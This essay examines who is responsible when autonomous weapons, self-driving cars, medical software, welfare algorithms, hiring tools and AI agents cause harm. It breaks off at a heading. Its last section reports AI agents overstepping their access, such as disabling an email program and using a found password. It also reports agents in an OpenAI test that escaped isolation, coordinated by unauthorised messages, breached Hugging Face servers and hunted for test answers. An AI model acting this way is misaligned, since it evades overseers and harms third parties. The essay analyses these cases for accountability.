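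US Defense Department policy requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon, and the policy doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Its scope is also open to dispute because, as Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In early June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

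The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without publishing it. Bloomberg journalists who saw the document found that it describes a human initiating actions in present systems, and envisages a move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used above, the human would move from in the loop to on the loop. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that, according to the document, the speed of war and adversaries' progress may also require "completely autonomous systems". Sparrow described much the same pressures in 2007. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be true, since the official was describing present practice and the doctrine is partly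 about the future.

International rules are further off. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. On 21 November, a conference in Geneva instead agreed to spend two more years working out an "instrument", as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. A group of government experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity, noting that in a UN committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations.

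Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The talks take place under a convention whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

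## Who is responsible when a self-driving car or a medical system causes harm?

According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Matthias's and Sparrow's arguments imply that we can't hold anyone responsible when a self-driving car hits someone. But the first self-driving test car to kill a pedestrian had a person in the driver's seat whose job was to stop it.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

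On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's backup driver, was behind the wheel.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's own records. The table follows the account in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

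| Seconds before impact | What Uber's system did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | It had not yet detected Herzberg. | She looked down. |
| 5.6 | It detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle. | She was looking down. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | It switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane. | She was looking down. |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path. | She was looking down. |
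| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her. | She was looking down. |
| 1.2 | It predicted a collision, but held off braking for one second. | She looked up about a second before impact. |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. | She was looking at the road. |
| 0.02 | It disengaged. | She turned the wheel. |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

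Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay because they were worried about false alarms. Whenever avoiding a crash would take very hard braking, the system waited while it checked the hazard or the backup driver took over. It did not alert her when the wait began. If the system could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit after the wait, it would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

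The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times, varying how Herzberg walked. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

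### What the driver and the company could have done

Vasquez spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards the place where, the NTSB found, she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers said at her sentencing that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at work messages on another. Either way, she wasn't watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time.

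Vasquez therefore had enough control to prevent the death, and she knew that watching the road was her job. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully after coming to rely on it.

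Uber could have planned for this. Its test cars originally carried two people, but about five months before the crash Uber removed the second, who could have noticed a hazard or reminded the driver to look up. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber's self-driving division had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, without experience in that job.

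Nobody at Uber needed to predict that its software would take a woman for a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, although Matthias could say, probably correctly, that nobody did. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its drivers had reported people crossing away from crosswalks, and its training prepared them for it. People had also chosen the rule against braking, so it wasn't something a machine had learned.

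When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. The software now kept its record of an object's movements when it reclassified the object. Each car again carried two people, and a camera triggered an alarm if the driver looked away for several seconds. A pedestrian in the road and a bored driver are among the first things anyone testing such a car should plan for, even though missing precautions are always easier to see after someone has died.

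### Who was charged

The county where Herzberg died had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, a prosecutor from another county. In a March letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The letter cites a thorough review of the evidence but doesn't explain the conclusion. It recommends that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen that night.

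Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, because it had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only". Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and ended its Arizona tests soon after the crash, as Fortune (2019) reported.

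The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor assessment of risk, Uber's weak oversight of its drivers, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, so these findings don't rank blame. The prosecutor's decision doesn't clear Uber morally either, since a company can do wrong without committing a crime.

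There was no responsibility gap in Tempe. Vasquez was to blame for not watching, and people at Uber were to blame for relying on her to watch while doing so little to make sure she did. Identifying those people is harder, but that is the problem of many hands. Vasquez could have prevented the crash, so she wasn't simply a moral crumple zone. Still, she was the only person a court punished, and the attention on her made it easier to overlook the people who had arranged her work.

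It is less clear whether anyone offloaded responsibility. The recordings show where Vasquez was looking but not whether she thought the driving was no longer her responsibility, since people can neglect a task they know is theirs.

If Vasquez had been watching the road and Herzberg had stepped out from behind a parked lorry one second before the impact, Vasquez would not be to blame. Uber might still be, because its system delayed braking. If Uber had also taken every reasonable precaution, nobody would be to blame. Himmelreich's test would still count this as an accident rather than a responsibility gap, because no human driver could have stopped from 44 mph in one second.

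### Two-thirds the driver, one-third Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer, keep its distance from other cars and brake in an emergency, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

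In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee wasn't a defendant because he had already settled with the victims' side. The law firm Hanson Bridgett puts total compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of that $129 million was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate.

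The percentages determine how much Tesla pays, but they don't measure blame. If responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided, Tesla's share doesn't reduce McGee's blame for taking his eyes off the road. Owing compensation doesn't show that Tesla was to blame, either. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla, points out that the victims' side relied only on strict liability, under which a company can owe compensation for a defective product even if it wasn't careless, and that the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability.

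The punitive damages are more relevant to blame, because Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The foundation argues that Tesla committed neither. It says Autopilot met industry standards, Tesla worked to reduce misuse, and McGee ignored repeated warnings. McGee admitted that he was speeding and had looked down to reach for his phone.

Those are good reasons to blame McGee, but they don't clear Tesla. Meeting an industry's standards is a weak moral defence if the industry already knows that those standards aren't enough. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB asked six makers of similar systems to find better ways of detecting and alerting inattentive drivers. A warning to pay attention is also less effective if the company's other claims suggest that drivers don't need to. The victims' side says the jury heard enough to conclude that McGee was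 misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

Within a month of the verdict, Tesla requested a new judgment or trial, arguing that the car was not defective and that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries (Tesla, 2025). The trial judge refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). In November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

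Whoever wins, there was no responsibility gap, because McGee was to blame on either side's account and they disagree only about whether Tesla was too. McGee may have offloaded some responsibility, but offloading is different from trusting a car too much. A driver who thinks his car will stop for anything is mistaken about the car. He is offloading responsibility if he thinks that whether it stops is no longer up to him.

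Tesla's defence shifts responsibility from the machine to the person using it. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes blaming the driver as the company's usual strategy, and says it worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking. The strategy is less persuasive when the victim is a bystander like Benavides Leon, who had not accepted the risks of using Autopilot, even if McGee, the driver, had.

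### When there is no driver to blame

Vasquez and McGee both had a duty to watch the road. But if a car can drive itself without anyone watching, a passenger who falls asleep is no more to blame for a crash than someone asleep in the back of a taxi.

A simple rule would make the company that vouches for a car's driving responsible for it whenever the car is driving itself. The person inside would remain responsible for what she still controls, such as getting the brakes repaired after a warning. This would remove the temptation to blame whoever was sitting in front. It would also give the company a reason to find faults before they killed someone, since it could no longer blame an inattentive driver.

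Responsibility is difficult to assign when a car drives itself for part of a journey and then asks a person to take over. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly. The question is slightly misleading for Vasquez, because she was supposed to be watching all along. But a driver who was allowed to read a book has to put it down, look up and work out what is happening, so it would be absurd to blame them for failing to take over within the 0.2 seconds that Uber's alert gave. Responsibility should pass to the driver only once they have had time to do that, and the car should be able to stop safely if they don't respond.

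A company can be answerable for a harm even when no one is to blame for it. If a driverless car kills a cyclist who was in plain view, although its makers took all reasonable care, the company must explain the death and perhaps pay compensation, but on Himmelreich's test there is still a responsibility gap. Removing the driver removes a convenient scapegoat, but it may also expose a gap that blaming the driver would have hidden.

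### A missed tumour

In medicine, the person using the machine usually has more time than Vasquez did, but may know much less about how it fails. Suppose a company sells a program that finds 95 of every 100 lung tumours on chest X-rays, and states in the instructions that it tested the program on modern machines. A hospital also uses the program on X-rays from old portable machines, where it finds only 80 in 100. Of 300 patients whose tumours should show up on these X-rays, the program misses 60 instead of 15. A doctor relies on the program for one of those 60, and the patient's cancer spreads.

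The developer is to blame if it knew about the problem with portable machines and kept quiet, or if it could easily have guessed that hospitals would use them and didn't test the program on their X-rays. If it clearly told hospitals not to use the program on X-rays from portable machines, most of the blame moves to the hospital. The hospital's managers should have read the instructions and tried the program on their own X-rays before relying on it.

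How much the doctor is to blame, like the supervisor at the bank, depends on what her employer told her and how much time it gave her. If the hospital called the program reliable and allowed her 20 seconds for each X-ray, much of the blame belongs to whoever set that pace.

There is no responsibility gap here, because the hospital, at least, was careless. As with McGee, the doctor may have offloaded responsibility or merely trusted the machine too much. The managers could offload it too, by telling themselves that a doctor checks every X-ray.

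### The doctor who can't win

Doctors can also face blame for disagreeing with the program. Suppose a doctor thinks a shadow on an X-ray is harmless, but the program marks it as a possible tumour. If she overrules the program and the patient turns out to have cancer, his family can blame her for ignoring the warning. But if she follows the program and orders a needle biopsy, the needle may puncture the lung of a healthy patient, who can then blame her for setting aside her own judgement.

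Hindsight makes a doctor's decision to overrule a diagnostic program look worse than it was. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 X-rays, 50 show cancer. The program correctly marks 45 of these and wrongly marks 4% of the other 9,950, which is 398. Only 45 of the 443 marked X-rays, or about 10%, show cancer, so a good doctor should expect to overrule the program on about nine in ten of the X-rays it marks. But a court will probably hear only about a case in which she was wrong to overrule it. Jurors who don't know how often the program raises false alarms may think she ignored a reliable warning.

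A program's failure to mark a tumour can protect a doctor just as unfairly. Suppose two doctors glance at the same kind of X-ray, and both miss a tumour they should have seen. The first doctor's program missed it too, so she can say that even the computer found nothing. The second doctor's program marked it before she reported the X-ray as clear. The second doctor is more to blame if she ignored the mark, because it gave her a reason to look again. But the first doctor was careless too, and the program's mistake doesn't excuse hers.

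It would be fairer to judge a doctor by what she did with the warning than by whether she agreed with it. If she looked at the shadow again, compared it with an older X-ray, or asked a colleague, and had a sensible reason for overruling the program, she isn't to blame for being wrong. A hospital could help by having doctors record their reasons and by tracking the program's false alarms.

If doctors expect more blame for overruling the program than for following it, they will follow it too often. The officials who delayed a useful drug for fear of approving a dangerous one were responding to the same kind of incentive. A doctor who orders a biopsy to protect herself may not trust the program at all. She may follow it because she knows that people will hold her responsible, although from outside this could look like automation bias or moral offloading. Reminding her that the decision is hers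 would make her follow the program even more.

### How driving and medicine differ from war

Sparrow demands that someone be responsible for every death in war because armies owe respect to the enemies they kill on purpose. Car companies and hospitals don't intend the harm they cause, so if they have taken proper care, they can call a death an accident without disrespecting the victim. Sparrow's argument therefore gives us little reason to ban a driverless car just because it might kill someone without anybody being to blame.

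The person at risk may also benefit from the machine. A patient whose tumour the program misses was still better off with the program if her doctor, working alone, would have been more likely to miss it. An enemy soldier gains nothing from a weapon used against him. Civilians might benefit if the weapon is more accurate than the alternative, but Simpson and Müller had to argue at length that this makes the risk to them fair.

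Patients can agree to the risk, too. A hospital can tell a patient that software will help read her X-ray and offer her an alternative. Her consent covers errors by a program the hospital has tested properly, but not the hospital's failure to test it. Her consent counts for little if she has no real alternative, or if nobody tells her how often the program is wrong.

Pedestrians are in a worse position than patients. Herzberg hadn't agreed to take part in Uber's test, and the unfinished system did nothing to make her safer. If driverless cars eventually make the roads safer for everyone, including pedestrians, the risk will be easier to justify. While a company is still testing whether its car is safe, it imposes a risk on strangers mainly for other people's future benefit and its own profit. It therefore owes them more care than it owes a customer who has chosen the car.

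Insurance is another difference between civilian and military systems. Drivers and hospitals can pay into a scheme that compensates people who are hurt, even when nobody is at fault, whereas an army doesn't insure the people it attacks. Compensation can't make up for a death, but it can cover years of medical care without making the victim wait for someone to prove fault.

Even then, the victims' families will want to know what happened. Sparrow thought that a dead soldier's relatives were entitled to know who was responsible and why. Herzberg's relatives were entitled to the same, though nobody had meant to kill her. They would not have learned why the car didn't brake from the settlement or from Vasquez's guilty plea. The NTSB could tell them because Uber handed over the car's records and the investigators were trying to explain the crash rather than decide whom to punish.

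## Do governments and companies shift responsibility onto automated decisions?

People who receive an automated decision from a welfare office or an employer often learn much less about it than Herzberg's relatives learned about the crash, even when the software is far simpler than Uber's. Matthias's argument doesn't apply to simple software, because its makers can read every rule and predict what it will do. If nobody takes responsibility for what such software decides, the reason must be how the organisation has arranged the work.

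### How Australia turned honest declarations into debts

Australians on income support declare their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began instead to take the income that an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divide it evenly among the fortnights. If the average implied that someone had been overpaid, and they didn't show otherwise, the department demanded the money back. Australians came to call the scheme Robodebt.

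Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. In each of the other 13 fortnights she receives a benefit of A$550, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules). She truthfully declares no earnings for those fortnights. But her old employer reports that she worked the whole year and earned A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

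| Each fortnight after she loses her job | In fact | According to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$100 |
| Overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$5,850, and a 10% penalty makes it A$6,435.

The department had compared tax records with recipients' declarations for years, but staff used to investigate the differences. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. From late 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to find the evidence, according to the Royal Commission into the scheme, whose overview the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023).

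Recipients had to account for earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. Some recipients had moved and never saw the letter, and the department averaged their income when they didn't reply. Others confirmed online that the annual figure was correct, without any warning that the department would average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

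### Who knew

In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not comply with the legislation their department was responsible for. The same year, a Human Services analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small, but their frequency was a very good reason to stop.

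In February 2015, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing saying that the scheme would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later said no legislation was needed and didn't mention averaging. The Royal Commission concluded that Morrison, who later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the advice had changed.

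By early 2017, newspapers were running many stories about false debts. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, asked for legal advice on the scheme, Social Services first withheld the 2014 warning and then sent it with a false explanation. The Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers quoted his report for years. In 2018 a law firm told Social Services in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the draft was never finalised and nobody acted on it.

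The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that they couldn't prove a debt. It later agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel A$1.751 billion in debts. The scheme ended up costing the government about A$565 million, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023). The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme.

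There was no responsibility gap here, because people with the power to stop the scheme knew, or should have known, what was wrong with it. It is much less clear whether they felt that the decisions weren't theirs. The commission inferred that the chief lawyer at Human Services avoided recommending independent advice because senior executives feared the professional consequences of being told that averaging was unlawful. If so, those executives knew that others would hold them responsible.

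An organisation can therefore shift responsibility, even if none of its members feels less responsible, by arranging the work so that nobody has to act as though a particular decision were theirs.

### How a decision loses its owner

This usually takes four steps, and Robodebt went through all of them:

1. **Someone writes a rule into software.** Staff had occasionally used averaging before, usually with the recipient's agreement. Robodebt made it the automatic result of not supplying other evidence.
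2. **The official who applies the rule can't change it.** Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and her director that the process missed information she needed to calculate a debt. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, who, the commission found, failed to engage with her concerns.
3. **The official who could change the rule doesn't deal with individual cases.** When members of an appeals tribunal ruled that an average couldn't prove a debt, the department corrected that person's debt and went on averaging everyone else's income.
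4. **The person affected has nobody to question.** The department deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off its letters so that people would have to reply online. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation.

Taylor could truthfully say that she hadn't chosen the rule, which is a fairly good excuse because she also tried to get it changed. Her superiors could say that they hadn't applied the rule to anyone, but that is a bad excuse because she and the tribunal had told the department what it was doing.

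The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1996) warned in *Accountability in a computerized society* that computers would make it harder to hold people accountable. Besides the problem of many hands, she described how people blame a computer as if it were a moral actor (the "computer as scapegoat") and excuse software errors as unavoidable "bugs". She also objected that companies own software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, argues that these barriers remain for systems that learn from data.

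In Robodebt, officials usually shifted the blame to recipients. They repeatedly said they used averaging only as a "last resort", when someone hadn't supplied better information, which implied that recipients had caused their own false debts. Bugs also helped protect the scheme, though not in the way Nissenbaum described. The online system sometimes crashed or deleted people's declarations, and the minister spent months improving it in 2017, but the scheme kept averaging, which was working exactly as its designers intended.

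The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined the term "moral outsourcing" for blaming technology, as when a manager says that an algorithm rejected a job applicant. Some philosophers use "agency laundering" for a more deliberate practice, in which someone obscures his own responsibility by having a technology or procedure act for him, so that others can't demand an account. Robodebt fits the second term better, because agency laundering doesn't require anyone to believe that the computer is to blame.

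Asaro's work on predictive policing suggests that responsibility can begin to disappear before anyone writes a program. Police officers, prosecutors and judges have some discretion over how to classify a crime. Once they record a category, the data no longer show that anyone made a judgement. Chicago's police had a list of people whom software rated as likely to be involved in a shooting, and the list didn't separate likely victims from likely offenders. An officer who treats a man as a threat because he is on the list may think she is following the data, when she is relying on other people's judgements that she can't examine. Asaro thinks the police should ask what they owe the people on the list, such as protection or help, because that question makes it harder to forget that someone has to decide how to treat them.

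### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. It used software that learned to score applications for risk, with nationality as one of the factors, and staff then checked the applications with high scores. But officials and judges, not the software, decided how much parents had to repay. They read the law as requiring parents to return a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, which ruined many families. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

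The Dutch software was closer than Robodebt to the systems Matthias described, because nobody had written out how it should weigh the factors. But people had chosen to let it use nationality, and people insisted on full repayment.

### A hiring program used by many employers

Companies can divide responsibility between the firm that makes a decision and the firm that supplies the software. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with disabilities, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applicants. He says the software rejected him between 80 and 100 times and discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday called the case "without merit" at the time, and in June 2026 it said the suit's claims were false (ITPro, *'The claims in the suit are false'*). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

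Workday may have to answer for alleged discrimination by its hiring software. Judge Rita Lin accepted that the company could be the employers' "agent", meaning that it legally acted on their behalf, though not that it was an employment agency. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that employers had plausibly handed over their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. In May 2025 Lin let the age discrimination claim go forward nationwide, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination lawsuit over Workday's AI hiring tools can proceed as class action*. In June 2026 she also allowed one applicant's claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment, but dismissed a claim about Asian Americans on procedural grounds.

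Without a ruling like this, an employer could say that it relied on Workday's software, and Workday could say that employers decide whom to hire. An applicant would also struggle to prove a case alone, because one rejection looks like bad luck. Each employer sees only its own applicants, so a pattern might show up only across many companies. Treating Workday as an agent makes it legally answerable alongside the employers. But the lawsuit concerns legal responsibility and gives no evidence about whether recruiters feel less responsible when software sorts applicants.

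### Can written rules make responsibility easier to find?

Defenders of automation can reply that human discretion hides responsibility at least as well. If 500 officers each used their own judgment to assess debts, a prejudiced or lazy officer might go unnoticed for years, and a claimant who won an appeal would prove only that one officer had been wrong. A written rule applies to everyone, so critics can test it and a court can strike it down.

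Robodebt partly supports this. The commission could trace averaging to a June 2014 proposal from a particular branch of Human Services. When Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, her argument applied to everyone whose debt was based only on averaging. The department understood this danger, and in an earlier case it had recalculated the claimant's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

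But it took a Royal Commission with 115 witnesses and over 958,000 government documents to find out who had done what. A written rule makes responsibility easier to find only if outsiders can see the rule and who approved it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that departments explain their automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and release their rules and algorithms for experts to examine. It also called for standards on recording important decisions. In March 2026, the member of parliament Kate Chaney was still asking for stronger regulation of automated decisions in government (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

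Programs that learn from past decisions weaken the case for automation, because they may have no written rule to publish. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and automated decision making* (2023) adds that such programs often reproduce the biases of the people whose decisions they learned from. It also notes that a computer can't consider kinds of information it wasn't built to receive, whereas an official can listen to an unexpected explanation.

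The Robodebt commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. But putting people back was not enough, because an official who has to apply the same bad rule by hand will produce the same false debt. In 2017 the department introduced a manual step before it calculated a debt by averaging, yet it still used averaging for between 52% and 66% of debts over the next three financial years.

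### Blame or an answer?

Officials have been blamed for Robodebt but have faced little punishment. In March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission didn't refer either of them to prosecutors because their key admissions to investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*.

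SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption commission cleared Morrison and attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to the departments' shortcomings. He welcomed the findings and said he had relied on departmental advice that was wrong, according to AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair*. *How Humans Judge Machines* found that delegating work to AI tends to concentrate responsibility higher up the chain of command. If so, the public may hold ministers responsible after a scandal like this, while ministers blame their officials.

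For someone with a false debt, the more urgent loss is answerability. The woman who supposedly owes A$6,435 needs somebody who can tell her where the figure came from and cancel it. If she could reach that person in the first week, one phone call might fix the mistake. Learning years later which official misled whom also matters, but by then she has already faced the debt collectors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nissenbaum also treats answerability as a crucial part of responsibility.

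Blame can make it harder to find out what went wrong. Officials hid the legal advice on Robodebt partly because they feared the consequences for themselves if it came out, so threatening harsher punishment for the original mistake might have made them hide it more carefully. It would be better to punish concealment more severely than error. The Royal Commission found no evidence that the two officials behind the 2014 proposal knew at the time that its use of income averaging was unlawful. They had misread one section of the Social Security Act, and a colleague who knew the law could have corrected them before the department sent any letters.

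## Who answers for AI agents that do what nobody asked for?

People who use AI agents can't work out what an agent will do by reading a rule, the way officials could work out what Robodebt would do to claimants. An agent works towards a goal through a long series of steps, such as searching the web, running code and sending emails, and its user may not expect or see most of them.

### Many steps, many copies, several people

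Suppose a florist tells an AI agent to get her a refund from a supplier. The agent finds a password in an old email, logs in to the supplier's accounts and pays her the money. The florist asked only for a refund. The firm that sold her the agent gave it access to her email but didn't train the model behind it. The company that trained the model never saw the email. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that an AI agent, unlike an estate agent hired by a landlord, works under instructions from its developer as well as its user.

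This split makes it harder to find the person to blame, but someone may still be to blame. If the firm knew that its agent would use any password it came across and didn't warn the florist, the firm is to blame. If she ignored a warning, she is. There is a responsibility gap only if none of the three could reasonably have expected the agent to do this.

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave. In one case, someone other than the agent's owner asked it to protect a secret in an email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program altogether. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the owner who hadn't restricted access, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted use of its machine, or the company that trained the model.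 Several of them could have prevented the outcome, so this looks more like the problem of many hands than a responsibility gap.

Agents can also pass instructions to each other. In another case, someone planted a link to a set of rules in one agent's memory and could still edit the rules afterward. That agent then sent the link to a second agent, though nobody had asked it to. The second agent's owner might never learn where the rules came from.

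Running many copies of an agent makes overstepping predictable. Suppose each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going beyond what the user wanted. Over a job of 200 steps, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or about 18%. If 1,200 copies each do a job of that length independently, about 218 of them will overstep. A company that runs 1,200 copies should therefore expect trouble, even though someone who runs one agent once might reasonably not.

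But copies that share what they find aren't independent. If one finds a way past a barrier, the rest can use it too, so a failure that looked rare in testing may suddenly become common.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software inside a closed environment. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave messages for each other, got online, and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. They broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages without authorisation, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

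Most of the agents already had the answers they needed. They kept going because a published description of the test suggested that their scores also depended on how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". That is true of the break-in, but people had made the decisions that led up to it:

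- **The test.** OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, 93% came from those 198.
- **The safeguards.** OpenAI left out protections that its customers' versions have. It later found that restoring ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make attempts to compromise its systems more than 100 times rarer.
- **The monitoring.** OpenAI had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of danger, but didn't run it on these tests. By its own estimate, the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

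OpenAI had also received warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents getting online without permission. In early July, the agents' activity crashed a shared system, and security staff repaired it and let the tests resume. The leaders handling the crash didn't know about the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of these warnings.

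OpenAI's best defence is that a test of dangerous abilities has to run without some safeguards, or it will measure the safeguards instead of the model. The agents also escaped through previously unknown flaws. These points may excuse removing safeguards that restrict a model, but not leaving out monitors that only observe it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails in its products would have identified the incident as unsafe.

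OpenAI wrote that "this incident should never have occurred" and admitted weaknesses in how it had handled the early signs. It delayed training runs, moved staff to safety work, and set clearer rules about who can stop a test. Its account refers to teams and leaders without naming them, and doesn't mention disciplining anyone. The company was to blame, but outsiders can't tell how much any particular person was to blame. For example, the staff who repaired the system in July may have acted sensibly on what they knew if nobody had told them about the warning from May.

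### The Medicare portal

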